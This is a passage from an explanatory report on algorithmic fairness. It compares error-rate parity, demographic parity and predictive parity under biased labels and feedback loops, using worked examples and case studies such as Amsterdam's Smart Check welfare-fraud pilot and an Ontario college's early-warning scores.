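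They ran the analysis on 14 standard data sets, training 18 predictors for each with three common types of model and six fairness criteria. Demographic parity was the most robust criterion. Equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates were more fragile, and equalised odds was more fragile than either because it was scored by the larger of the gaps in those two rates. Predictive parity did worst on average, although the order varied between data sets. In one test, a predictor trained to satisfy equalised odds on American census data could have had the largest possible violation with only 5% of labels wrong and 5% of people missing.

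These are worst cases, so they show how little a passing result guarantees without further assumptions, not how unfair the predictors were. Demographic parity did well because it doesn't use labels, so only missing people can affect it, not wrong labels. That makes it easy to measure reliably, but it doesn't show that equal selection rates are the right goal.

A second predictor for history 1 shows why the criteria differ. Suppose it accepts 80% of the actually qualified and 20% of the actually unqualified in each group. It cannot distinguish the 200 misrecorded people from B's other qualified members, so it accepts 80% of them, or 160. An auditor who relies on the labels then gets the figures in the last column.

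| | Group A | Group B, in fact | Group B, on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| TPR | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| FPR | 20% | 20% | 37% |
| PPV | 80% | 80% | 48% |

The auditor measures the selection rate and TPR correctly but overestimates the FPR by 17 points and underestimates the PPV by 32 points. The predictor therefore fails equalised odds, and an employer who responded by cutting acceptances from B until its FPR was 20% would turn qualified people away.

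The correct TPR follows from a general result that Fawkes and colleagues prove. The TPR measured on the labels equals the real TPR, however many labels are wrong, if the managers never recorded an unqualified person as qualified and if, within each group, the predictor accepts qualified people at the same rate whether or not they were recorded correctly.

So equal true positive rates can sometimes be a sound test even on biased records. But the second condition fails badly for the predictor critics have in mind, which predicts the labels perfectly. It accepts every correctly recorded person and none of the misrecorded ones, which is possible only if something on file, such as an address or a style of name, reveals whom the managers were prejudiced against within B. Rich data and accurate training make a predictor more likely to find such clues, and if it does, equal rates on the records are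 no longer evidence about the real rates.

### Accurate predictions of unjust outcomes

Now suppose every label is correct. Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, imagines a pretrial risk assessment that predicts without error which defendants will reoffend if released. It has equal error rates and is calibrated, since perfect prediction is one of the two exceptions to the impossibility theorems. Yet black defendants reoffend at higher rates than white defendants, so the tool rates a larger share of them high risk, and courts that follow it detain a larger share of them. At Broward County's rearrest rates, it would rate 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants high risk.

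Green attributes the difference to past and present discrimination, which has left black Americans living in conditions that make crime more likely. He rejects the idea that they are inherently more criminal, and holds that the difference remains after accounting for biased policing, which makes this a version of history 2. Detention takes away people's freedom, makes conviction more likely and harms their job prospects. In Green's view, the perfect tool would in effect punish black communities for conditions others imposed on them, while appearing fair.

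The example refutes the idea that equal error rates guarantee a just result, but it is debatable how much more it shows. Detention may also protect people, and people are harmed when a tool misses dangerous defendants. Mayson notes that most violent crime is within racial groups, so the victims of wrongly released black defendants would mostly be black. Green also compares a perfect tool with a just society, but courts actually choose between an imperfect tool and an unaided judge. The racial gap in COMPAS ratings was twice the gap in rearrests, so a perfect predictor of rearrest would halve the gap in ratings. Green acknowledges that perfect prediction would help low-risk black defendants whom a judge might stereotype.

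Sometimes the institution that makes the prediction also helps cause the outcome. Fawkes and colleagues extend their bank example by having the bank set interest rates as well as approve loans. High interest makes default more likely. If the bank charges one group more, that group will default more often, and the bank will be partly responsible for the difference in base rates. The records of those defaults will still be accurate, and if the bank follows a predictor trained on them, it will lend to fewer of the group's members.

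Mayson argues that all prediction assumes the future will resemble the past unless somebody intervenes. If an event happened more often to one group in the past, an accurate method will predict it more often for that group. This applies to a judge's hunches as much as to an algorithm. She compares abandoning algorithms, as some critics propose, to replacing a clear mirror with a cloudy one, because she expects hunches to be at least as unequal and harder to inspect.

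She also insists on asking what caused a disparity in arrests before trying to fix it. Some people in the debate assume the cause is always biased policing, and others assume it is always different rates of offending. In 2017 the black arrest rate was at least twice the white rate for every type of offence except drink-driving, drunkenness and breaches of the liquor laws, and about seven times the white rate for murder and robbery. It is impossible to tell from these figures alone which explanation is right, and the answer may well differ between marijuana possession and murder.

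The answer matters because better measurement fixes only one of the problems. In history 1, the employer could give all the applicants a reliable test of the skills the job needs. The test would identify 500 qualified people in B, and a perfect predictor of the corrected labels would select 500 from each group. In history 2, the same test would confirm that only 300 people in B are qualified, because it can't make up for the schooling others missed, and the predictor would still select 300.

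Real records often contain both labeling errors and real differences caused by injustice. Suppose 400 people in B are qualified, but managers missed 100 of them, and 500 would have been qualified if not for bad schools. A reliable test would halve the gap in the labels, but the half caused by bad schools would remain. Mayson is stricter about crime data, arguing that courts should not use them to assess risk at all if nobody can make them reflect actual offending. If the data do reflect it, Mayson argues, no adjustment to the data or the predictor can remove the disparity, so reform should focus on how courts respond to risk.

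The medical case shows that the effect of accurate measurement depends on the response to a high score. Part of the extra illness among black patients is surely also an unjustly caused outcome, but a high score brings them extra care, so measuring illness accurately directs more help to the people whom injustice has harmed. In Green's example a high score leads to detention, so accurate measurement adds to the harm. Green's proposed reforms focus on changing the conditions before a decision and its consequences afterwards, rather than the prediction itself.

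### Two assumptions about what the records show

The employer cannot tell from its records which history it is dealing with. In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) built a mathematical framework around this difficulty. They distinguish the construct space, which contains the traits a decision is really about, from the observed space, which contains the things an institution can measure. A college might care about an applicant's perseverance, for example, but have only a questionnaire about it. Nobody can observe the construct space directly, so any claim about how it relates to the measurements is an assumption, and they set out two such assumptions.

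- **What you see is what you get.** The measurements preserve the real differences between people, apart from a small error. Applicants who are alike in ability look alike on file, and applicants who differ look different.
- **We're all equal.** The groups have nearly the same distribution of the trait in the construct space, whatever the measurements look like. Formally, the Wasserstein distance between any two groups is below some small number. This distance is the least amount of shifting that would turn one group's distribution into the other's.

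Only the first assumption is false in history 1, and only the second is false in history 2. Both are false in the mixed case, where 400 people in B are qualified and 300 are on record. Friedler and colleagues allow for the mixed case, noting that biased measurement can widen a difference that already exists.

They prove that each assumption supports a different kind of procedure. If the measurements are faithful, an institution that treats people alike when their records are alike will also treat people alike when they really are alike. If the groups are really equal, an institution that gives them the same distribution of decisions does not discriminate between them. But if the groups differ, giving them the same distribution disadvantages the group that is better at the task.

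Yeom and Tschantz extend the argument to fairness metrics. The first assumption supports equalised odds and the second supports demographic parity, because under its assumption each metric prevents disparity amplification while still permitting a perfect predictor of the real trait. Two people who agree about what fairness requires can therefore choose different metrics because they disagree about what happened in the past.

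The records cannot settle that disagreement because both histories produce the same ones, but other evidence sometimes can. Surveys can capture drug use that never led to an arrest, and medical tests showed that cost was a poor measure of illness. Friedler and colleagues cite research suggesting that verbal questions on the SAT, an American college admissions test, work differently for African American students, which casts doubt on the scores as a measure of their ability. Such evidence is harder to find for traits like potential or merit, which people define differently.

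The second assumption can also be read as a moral claim about which differences should count, and no such evidence could refute that claim. On this reading the groups do differ, but an institution should decide as if they did not, because the difference comes from things outside people's control, such as the quality of the local school. The employer in history 2 could accept this while knowing exactly how many people in B are qualified. Friedler and colleagues treat the two readings as one axiom because the mathematics is the same, but only the first is a claim about what people are like, which a reliable test could show to be false.

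Their college example shows why the two readings are hard to separate. An admissions office might want to reward ability at the time of application, innate potential at birth, or the ability applicants would have had if their class backgrounds had been equal. These are different constructs, and the same exam results could measure the first accurately and the third poorly. Counterfactual methods try to estimate the third. The office can therefore move from one assumption to the other by changing its view of what admission is for, without learning anything new about its applicants.

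The readings also differ in their practical consequences. If the employer selects 500 people from each group in history 1, all 1,000 can be qualified. In history 2, at least 200 of the 500 from B will be unqualified. Yeom and Tschantz prove that, with a real gap of 20 points, a predictor that satisfies demographic parity can have an average accuracy of at most 90% across the two groups. An employer who adopts the moral reading therefore has to train those 200 people or accept their mistakes, and a lender in the same position would be lending to people who are likely to default.

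## What happens after deployment and over repeated decisions

The comparisons so far cover a single round of decisions on a fixed set of records. But a loan, a job or a conviction changes someone's life, and so changes the records that institutions use for later decisions. A defender of equal error rates could therefore accept that the criterion reproduces much of today's gap between groups and still hope that it narrows the gap over the years. That would require error rates to stay equal once a predictor is in use, and people's circumstances or conduct to change in ways that narrow the gap.

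### Smart Check in Amsterdam

In 2019 Amsterdam's welfare department began work on Smart Check, a predictor meant to replace caseworkers in deciding which benefit applications need investigating. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes, and in more than half of cases they find nothing wrong. The city opened the project to reporters from the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw*, who published their findings in June 2025. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city consulted outside experts, tested for bias and kept gender, nationality and age out of the 15 characteristics that Smart Check used.

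The developers trained Amsterdam's welfare fraud algorithm on 3,400 past investigations. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", although caseworkers flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries.

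With Smart Check, a positive prediction is again bad for the person flagged. The city chose to equalise the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged. This "false positive share" is the FPR multiplied by the share of the group with a negative label. A perfect predictor always equalises it, since it flags nobody wrongly, so the measure is bias preserving, like equalised odds. It can still compare groups differently from the FPR, as the figures for the original model show.

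| | Dutch nationals | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not merit investigation (FPR) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the city's measure, applicants without Dutch nationality were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. By the FPR, they were 70% more likely. By the last measure, Dutch applicants were worse off, as white defendants were in the COMPAS dispute. These figures imply base rates of 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for the others. With that gap, even if the false positive shares were equal, non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong would still be about 30% more likely to face investigation than Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong.

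The original model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The developers responded by reweighting the training data. Among applicants who merited investigation, they gave Westerners more weight and non-Westerners less, and among the rest they did the reverse. This almost equalised the false positive shares of the two groups. The city made no such correction for other groups, and Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in false positive rate between full-time parents and everyone else grew.

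A live pilot followed between June and August 2023, with nearly 1,600 applications. Smart Check wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than others, and women 22% more often than men, whereas the original model had wrongly flagged non-Dutch nationals and men more often. Smart Check also sent more people for investigation than the city had intended, and it was no better than caseworkers at choosing them. The project's staff wanted about another year of testing, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later told the council that he could hardly have justified an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants. It went back to using caseworkers, whose decisions it had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals.

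Lighthouse Reports attributes the surplus of investigations to a cutoff that was too low. This is unsurprising given how many training cases merited investigation, and the city could easily have raised the cutoff. Lighthouse has no comparable explanation for the reversal of the bias, though chance may account for part of it because there were so few applications. The pilot was too short to affect anyone's later applications, but it does show that a correction fitted to old cases can fail on new ones. The survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) gives a general reason to expect this: the mix of applicants shifts with the economy and with who chooses to apply, so an institution has to keep maintaining fairness after launch.

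### Early-warning scores at an Ontario college

Amsterdam could retrain its own model, but many public bodies buy predictors from vendors whose contracts forbid retraining, so they can adjust only the scores. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tests what such adjustments achieve in the early-warning systems colleges use to find students at risk of dropping out.

The researchers used 168,550 records of first-semester students at a public college in Ontario. The label was whether a student completed the programme in the time allowed. Since they could not experiment on the vendor's model, they built a replica of the same general type and treated it as closed. They applied six published fairness methods to its scores and measured the results on 42,138 students whose records were held out of training.

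A positive prediction here means the student is predicted to succeed. A false positive is therefore a struggling student whom no adviser contacts, and a false negative is a successful student who takes up an adviser's time. The table gives the results by gender for two of the methods. The first limits differences in error rates by changing selected predictions. The second sets a separate cutoff for each group so that half of its members get a positive prediction, which amounts to demographic parity.

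| | TPR, women / men | FPR, women / men | Flagged as at risk, women / men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adjustment | 97% / 93% | 56% / 41% | 12% / 23% |
| Limit on error-rate differences | 99.8% / 99.5% | 84% / 73% | 4% / 9% |
| Equal shares of positive predictions | 59% / 64% | 12% / 12% | 51% / 52% |

The first method brought both error rates closer together by predicting success for almost everybody, so advisers would have missed 84% of the struggling women and 73% of the struggling men. McConvey and colleagues call this "fairness theatre", because the figures on an administrator's dashboard improve while the students are worse served. Women and men had started only 3.5 points apart in TPR, within the researchers' 5-point limit. But the test data also included 42 students whose gender the college had not recorded as male or female, and their TPR was 67%. The attempt to bring this group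 within the limit probably led the method to change 4,842 predictions.

McConvey and colleagues are nearly as critical of the second method, which they describe as equalising harm. That judgement depends on how many advisers a college has. The method would have flagged about 88% of struggling students, up from 44% of the women and 59% of the men. But it would also have flagged half of all students, and advisers can typically reach 8% to 25%.

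Two of the other methods, as the researchers implemented them, made the cruder mistake of treating the smaller group as the disadvantaged one. International students were the smaller group, but they already received positive predictions more often than domestic students (92% against 76%). Both methods widened this gap to about 20 points, and one raised the share of struggling international students whom advisers would miss from 56% to 77%.

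The exact rates are specific to the replica, but the lesson about equal error rates is more general, because the criterion limits the difference between two groups' error rates and not how high those rates are. McConvey and colleagues connect their results to structural critiques of such metrics, but they did not follow any students after an adjustment. They also point out that the college had run warning tools and support programmes for years without keeping records of whom these had helped. If an adviser kept a student from dropping out, the file lists the student as a success, and the next predictor learns that such students need no help.

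### How a loan changes later scores

Researchers have mostly used models to study what parity does over time. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) presents the best known, in which a bank uses credit scores to decide whom to lend to. Borrowers who repay gain points, borrowers who default lose points, and people without a loan keep the same score on average. Liu and colleagues then compare a group's average score before and after one round of lending.

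In the paper's simulation, repayment adds 75 points and default subtracts 150. Someone who repays with probability ρ can therefore expect a loan to change their score by

75ρ − 150(1 − ρ) = 225ρ − 150

A loan helps borrowers on average when their probability of repayment, ρ, is above two thirds. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan breaks even at a ρ of 80%, so it turns away people between 67% and 80% whom a loan would help on average. A parity rule can benefit a group if it leads the bank to lend to these people, but it can harm the group if the bank also lends to people whose ρ is far below two thirds.

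Suppose that out of every 1,000 people in group B, 200 have a 90% chance of repaying, 300 have a 75% chance and 500 have a 50% chance. Out of every 1,000 in group A, 800 have a 90% chance and 200 have a 40% chance. Without a fairness rule, the bank lends only to people with a 90% chance, who make up 80% of A and 20% of B. Suppose also that A is so much larger than B that the bank changes only its lending in B under either parity rule. Demographic parity then requires it to lend to 80% of B. Equal true positive rates require it to lend to 90% of the people in B who would repay, because it lends to 90% of those in A.

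| Lending rule | Loans per 1,000 in B | Change in B's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | 200 | +10.5 |
| Best for B's average score | 500 | +16.1 |
| Demographic parity | 800 | +4.9 |
| Equal true positive rates | 869 | +2.3 |
| Loans for everybody | 1,000 | −2.6 |

Liu and colleagues plot this relationship as an "outcome curve". As lending in B increases, the change in the group's average score rises to a peak at 500 loans. At 650 loans it has fallen back to the level that profit maximisation produces, and at 930 it reaches zero. They call the result improvement if the average rises, stagnation if it stays the same, and active harm if it falls. A rule causes relative harm if it leaves the group worse off than profit maximisation would, as both parity rules do here.

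Their theorems establish when each result occurs.

- **No rule.** A profit-maximising bank never causes active harm if it needs a higher chance of repayment to make money than the borrower needs to gain points.
- **Improvement.** Both parity rules can raise the group's average above the profit-maximising level. This happens when they increase lending moderately, which depends on the relative sizes of the groups as well as on their scores.
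- **Stagnation and harm.** If the disadvantaged group is a small enough part of the population, the bank mostly adapts to the larger group and may lend too much in the smaller one. The average stalls where the gains from repayment exactly offset the losses from default, and falls beyond that point.
- **Too little lending.** Demographic parity never reduces lending to the group with the lower selection rate. Equal true positive rates can, if the bank was already reaching a larger share of that group's repayers than of the other group's. This can happen when the disadvantaged group is itself very unequal.
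- **Underestimated scores.** If the bank underrates the group, it lends too little under every rule, so there is more room for a parity rule to help.

The analysis does not support a general ranking of demographic parity and equal true positive rates. For the simulation, Liu and colleagues used the same 2003 TransUnion scores as Hardt and colleagues, with a population that was 18% black and 82% white. When a default cost the bank four times the profit on a good loan, demographic parity lowered the black group's average score, while equal true positive rates raised it by about as much as profit maximisation did. When a default cost ten times the profit, the bank lent more cautiously and none of the rules caused active harm.

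All these results concern whether a group does better than before, and a group can do better while falling further behind. In the example, A's average score rises by 42 points, so the gap between A and B widens under every rule in the table. The same arithmetic gives a stronger result for equalised odds, which Liu and colleagues did not analyse. In a group with base rate p, repaid loans go to a share p × TPR of the members and defaulted loans to a share (1 − p) × FPR, so the average score changes by

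75 × p × TPR − 150 × (1 − p) × FPR

If TPR and FPR are the same in both groups, subtracting B's change from A's leaves

(base rate of A − base rate of B) × (75 × TPR + 150 × FPR)

This is positive whenever A has the higher base rate and the bank lends to anyone, so in this model a round of lending under equalised odds always widens the gap in average scores. If a lender used the predictor in the report's first table, which has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20% in both groups, A's average score would rise by 15 points and B's would fall by 3. A perfect predictor would raise both averages, by 37.5 points in A and 22.5 in B, and still widen the gap by 15. Liu and colleagues expect a higher false negative rate in one group to increase the disparity between groups. Equal error rates remove that cause of a widening gap, but not the one that comes from unequal base rates.

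The model's simplifications may make it wrong in practice. Its point values are assumptions, real scores have a ceiling that limits how far the better-off group can rise, and a refused loan may do damage that the model ignores. Liu and colleagues also warn that over longer periods economic conditions may matter more than anything the bank does. They suggest that an institution with a good model of outcomes should optimise those outcomes directly. It could maximise the disadvantaged group's average score for a fixed sacrifice of profit, which in the example would mean moving towards 500 loans. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) takes a similar approach, with an algorithm that lets the user cap the probability of returning a predictor with an unfair long-term impact.

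### How selection shapes the next labels

Institutions see outcomes only for the people they accept, so each round of acceptances determines which outcome labels are available later. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, show that this can badly mislead an audit.

Suppose the employer accepts 400 of the 500 qualified applicants in A and 160 of the 300 in B. The true positive rates (TPRs) are 80% and 53%. But the only qualified people the employer knows about are those it hired, so the TPR it can measure is 400 out of 400 in A and 160 out of 160 in B. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that the TPR gap is always zero when measured only on accepted people, so an audit using this data would show no gap even if the employer rejected almost every qualified person in B.

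The obvious remedy is to estimate the missing labels with a second predictor, which introduces errors of its own. Say that the estimates are right for A but find only 40 qualified people among B's rejected applicants, when there are really 140. The measured TPR in B is then 160 out of 200, or 80%, the same as in A. Valdrighi and colleagues give the general relation:

measured TPR = true TPR × (1 − r × e / q)

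Here r is the share of the group that the employer rejected, e is the average amount by which the estimates exceed the true labels among those people, and q is the share of the group with a positive label once the gaps are filled. In B, r × e is −0.1 and q is 0.2, so the true rate of 53% is multiplied by 1.5.

If the employer then trains its next predictor on these labels, B's base rate appears to be 20% instead of 30%. A predictor with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20% on the new records would select 32% of B, compared with 38% if the labels were correct. The mistake about people the employer never hired thus lowers the selection rate for their whole group, and checking for equal error rates on the records would not reveal this.

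An institution can break the loop by accepting some people whom the predictor would reject, to learn their outcomes. Valdrighi and colleagues built an algorithm that encourages this exploration and accounts for uncertainty about the missing labels. In simulations based partly on real data, it came close to the fairness and performance of a decision maker who could see every true label. But exploration requires the institution to knowingly take some risks, which is easier to accept in hiring than in releasing defendants.

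Selection can also affect who applies. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a feedback loop in which low admission rates discourage a group's members from applying, and the group may eventually vanish from the applicant pool. Equalised odds gives the group with the lower base rate a lower selection rate, so it does not prevent this loop if people judge their prospects by their group's admission rate.

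### Error rates as incentives

People may instead ask how much their own conduct would improve their chances. The strongest dynamic defence of equal error rates rests on this possibility. *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior* (Jung, Kannan and colleagues, 2020) drops the assumption that base rates are fixed and models people as choosing whether to commit a crime, knowing how a court decides guilt.

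The argument has four steps.

1. A person weighs the gain from a crime, and the punishment if convicted, against what life offers without it, such as a legal job. These quantities may differ between groups.
2. An innocent person may also be convicted. What deters crime is therefore the increase in the chance of conviction that comes from committing one, which is TPR − FPR.
3. To minimise crime, the court should make TPR − FPR as large as it can in every group.
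4. If guilt and innocence produce the same kind of evidence in every group, the same standard of evidence achieves this for all of them. The TPR and the FPR are then equal across groups.

A court that wanted only to classify people accurately would instead count membership in a high-crime group as evidence of guilt and convict that group's members on weaker evidence. Suppose the best common standard convicts 85% of the guilty and 15% of the innocent, so that TPR − FPR is 0.7. A weaker standard for one group might convict 95% of the guilty and 33% of the innocent, which reduces the difference to 0.62. The court convicts more of the guilty, but staying innocent now protects the group's members less. As Jung and colleagues explain, a group's crime rate is informative about its members but outside the control of any one of them, so punishing people for it only weakens their reason to obey the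 law.

The defence is powerful because the court in the model arrives at equal error rates without caring about fairness. It also applies to jobs and schooling. Jung and colleagues cite an older economic literature on groups that start out identical but end up different because employers expect them to. If an employer doubts that anyone in B has trained, its decisions may reward training in B so weakly that few people train. This confirms the employer's doubt, and equal error rates would break the cycle.

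Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, state the general condition. A person qualifies if

cost of qualifying ≤ stakes × (TPR − FPR)

where the stakes are the value to that person of a favourable decision. Set the stakes at 1, and let an employer have a TPR of 85% and an FPR of 15% in both groups. Everyone whose cost is at most 0.7 then qualifies. If costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in each group, 70% of A and 70% of B qualify. Had the employer previously given B's members a difference of only 0.3, just 30% of them would have qualified, and equal error rates would have closed a gap of 40 points.

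TPR − FPR is also the multiplier in the earlier formula for the selection gap. A more accurate predictor therefore passes more of an existing gap in base rates on to selection rates, but it also gives people a stronger reason to qualify. Which effect matters more depends on how much the label reflects a choice. Penn and Patty say that their model suits continuing choices such as tax compliance, but not past criminal records or medical diagnoses. The court in Jung and colleagues' model also judges a choice, namely whether someone has committed a crime, whereas COMPAS estimates whether someone will commit one from a history that the person can no longer change.

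### When qualifying costs one group more

Now suppose B's members went to worse schools or live further from training, so their costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1.5. The employer still has the same error rates for both groups, and people in B still qualify if their cost is at most 0.7. But only 47% of them (0.7/1.5) have costs that low.

| Costs in B | B qualified when TPR − FPR is 0.3 in B | B qualified when it is 0.7 | A qualified |
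|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| 0 to 1.5 | 20% | 47% | 70% |

Equal error rates still help B in the second row, where the gap falls from 50 points to 23. It then stays at 23 however often the employer repeats the decision, since nothing in the model makes qualifying easier. Better prediction would not close it either, because even with a perfect predictor, 100% of A and 67% of B would qualify, a gap of 33 points. Both groups have the same incentive to qualify, but injustice has made it harder for B to respond to it. In Jung and colleagues' own model, too, crime rates generally remain unequal when the groups have different alternatives to crime. They also cite Glenn Loury's 1977 argument that a non-discriminatory rule can let inherited differences persist, and that affirmative action may be needed to correct them.

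Penn and Patty contrast their model with work by Somerstep, Ritov and Sun in which decisions gradually change the population until the groups respond alike. If each generation that qualifies makes it easier for the next to qualify, equal incentives might eventually produce equal base rates. Penn and Patty assume instead that some inequalities are structural and do not correct themselves. Neither model establishes how the difficulty of qualifying changes over time in a real labour market.

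The defence also requires correct labels. In history 1, where managers misrecorded qualified people in B, a rule that matches the records perfectly selects all of A's qualified people but only 60% of B's. The true incentive is therefore 1 in A and 0.6 in B. If costs ran from 0 to 1 in both groups, everyone in A would qualify but only 60% of B would. The prejudice behind the false records would then have created a real difference in qualifications, which later managers could record accurately.

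If the evidence is less reliable for one group, equal error rates may no longer minimise crime or maximise qualification. This problem arises in practice, since the American credit scores were less accurate for minority applicants. Groups may also differ in their chances of being checked at all. Jung and colleagues extend their model to police who search one group more than another, and find that the court should still equalise error rates among those searched. But a person's incentive is then (TPR − FPR) multiplied by the chance of a search, so it can differ between groups even when the court treats them alike.

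Penn and Patty propose to change the stakes. If a favourable decision were worth 1.5 to people in B and 1 to people in A, 70% of each group would qualify at the same error rates. Since the base rates would then be equal, the PPVs would be equal too, and the conflict that divided ProPublica and Northpointe would disappear. The cost is that identical decisions would have different consequences depending on a person's group. Penn and Patty prove that this is unavoidable when one group has a smaller share of members below every possible level of cost. In their example, half of one group and 16% of the other would comply without any incentive, and they equalise the two at 50% by rewarding only the second group. (In the case of costs from 0 to 1.5, very high equal stakes would also work, because everybody would qualify, but only because the example assumes that no cost exceeds 1.5.)

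Equal stakes can be enough to equalise compliance when neither group has higher costs throughout. In another of their examples, a strong enough reward brings compliance to 84% in both groups. In a third, the groups become equal only if the institution penalises compliance, which lowers it to 16% in both. The remaining option is to reduce the cost of qualifying. If B's costs fell to the range from 0 to 1, 70% of each group would qualify with equal error rates and equal stakes. Penn and Patty consider this harder than adjusting rewards, because the deciding institution may be unable to observe or change people's costs.

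## Whether a predictor should be expected to correct injustice

An employer did not create the bad schools that made it harder for people in group B to qualify, and it may be unable to fix them, so one can reasonably ask why its predictor should have to make up for them. Some writers give equal error rates a limited role in addressing past injustice. Others think it is a mistake to demand this of a predictor, because predictors should be accurate and redistribution should happen elsewhere. Their critics reply that an accurate decision can itself wrong people already harmed by injustice.

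### Three views of equality of opportunity

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan explain the background to this disagreement in *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter of the same textbook as *Classification*. They distinguish narrow, middle and broad views of equality of opportunity.

On the narrow view, an institution should treat people alike if they are alike at the time of the decision. In history 2, worse schools left 300 people in B qualified instead of 500. Under this view, an employer that hires by present skill has done all it should, even if it hires fewer people from B. The view doesn't specify what counts as alike, so an employer that wanted staff willing to work for very little could satisfy it by treating equally desperate applicants equally.

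The broad view, which the philosopher John Rawls made famous, is that society as a whole should give people of equal ability and ambition equal prospects in life. The remedy for history 2 is therefore to fund B's schools properly, and no particular employer has to change how it hires.

On the middle view, decision makers are obliged not to perpetuate injustice. They should partly discount differences that injustice caused, even though the differences are real. The employer might overlook missing skills that it could teach on the job.

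| View | Who has to act | Who pays | Closest statistical criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Decision maker | Nobody | Similar treatment of similar individuals |
| Middle | Decision maker | Decision maker, who may pass the cost on | Several, including error-rate parity |
| Broad | Government | Taxpayers | Demographic parity |

The limits of the middle view are unclear. At its extreme, it could require a bank to make a large loan to someone who cannot repay it but could have if their ancestors had not been oppressed. Barocas and colleagues find the view more plausible in the case of an insurer who ignores an expensive illness that a customer could not help. They also cite the economist John Roemer, who traces such disputes to disagreement about when the competition for good positions starts. For example, someone might want a college to allow for an applicant's poor schooling but think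 an employer should judge an experienced candidate for a senior job on what they have done.

In the chapter, Barocas and colleagues connect error-rate parity to the middle view. They start by assuming that ability and ambition even out across large groups. If base rates still differ a lot, the cause is probably people's circumstances. An institution that acts on the difference may make those circumstances worse, but the data available at the time of a decision seldom show whether it will. Barocas and colleagues therefore use mistakes as a rough measure of the burden on each group. They care mainly about mistakes that deprive people of freedom or opportunity, such as detaining a defendant who would not have reoffended. Needless detention also hurts the defendant's family and neighbours, so a group that suffers more of it may fall further behind.

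This is a reason to count needless detentions, but the false positive rate (FPR) is an odd way to count them. To measure the burden on a community, it is more natural to divide by the whole community, as Amsterdam did with Smart Check. In Broward County, COMPAS wrongly rated 22% of all black defendants and 14% of all white defendants higher risk. That is a ratio of about 1.5, compared with 1.9 for the FPRs. Families also suffer when a court detains someone who would have reoffended, so even Green's perfect predictor would burden black communities more than white ones.

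Error-rate parity fits the middle view only loosely, because that view is about discounting the effects of injustice on people's qualifications, whereas error rates measure mistakes against labels that already contain those effects. Barocas and colleagues call error-rate parity the hardest of the main criteria to connect rigorously to any moral idea. They value it as a starting point for investigation and as a way to press institutions to improve their predictions or ask whether they should be predicting at all.

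### Unequal errors as evidence

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) makes a more careful case for looking at errors, starting from the difference between belief and action. A civil jury and a criminal jury might be equally confident that one man punched another. The civil jury could still rightly make him pay damages while the criminal jury rightly refused to convict him, because a wrongful conviction is much worse than a wrongful award. In her view, predictive parity concerns how much a court should believe a score, while fairness is mostly about what the court then does.

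The ratio of an institution's FPR to its false negative rate should reflect how it weighs the two kinds of mistake. Airport security accepts many false alarms to avoid missing one terrorist. Criminal courts follow the jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. For COMPAS, the ratio was 1.6 for black defendants (45% to 28%) and 0.5 for white defendants (23% to 48%). It looks as if the tool's users had decided, in Hellman's phrase, to "treat blacks like terrorists and whites like Englishmen".

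Hellman then explains why this appearance is misleading. Blackstone's ratio is about people with a given amount of evidence against them, but overall error rates also include people with more or less evidence against them. If the police arrested the first 100 people they met in the street, a court applying its usual standard would release nearly all of them, and its ratio of mistakes would be far from ten to one. Similarly, a single cutoff produces different ratios in two groups if one group tends to have higher scores. Unequal ratios therefore do not amount to unfairness. But when the group that fares worse has a history of mistreatment, Hellman thinks unequal ratios give an institution reason to spend more on checking its data and to hesitate before acting on differences that earlier injustice may have caused.

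The legal scholar Aziz Huq would rather add up a tool's harms and benefits for a racial minority as a whole, including people it saves from crime. Hellman responds with the example of an exam that wrongly gives many well-prepared men a C. Unprepared men who never sat the exam might gain, because they would face weaker competition for jobs, but nobody would conclude that the exam was fair to the men who took it. The example shows that whether a tool is fair to the people it scores is a separate question from whether it benefits their group overall, but not that fairness among the people scored matters more than crime victims' safety.

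The error ratio is an imperfect warning of injustice because a perfect predictor would make no errors, however unjust the base rates. The gap in base rates is a more direct warning, and an institution can see it before building a predictor. Hellman looks at errors anyway because they show how that gap affects people.

Errors are much better evidence in face recognition. The correct answer is whose face is in the picture, and nobody is more or less qualified to be recognised. Barocas and colleagues add that there is little inherent uncertainty, since the answer already exists and a good enough system can find it. If mistakes are harmful and affect one group more often, the disparity is hard to justify.

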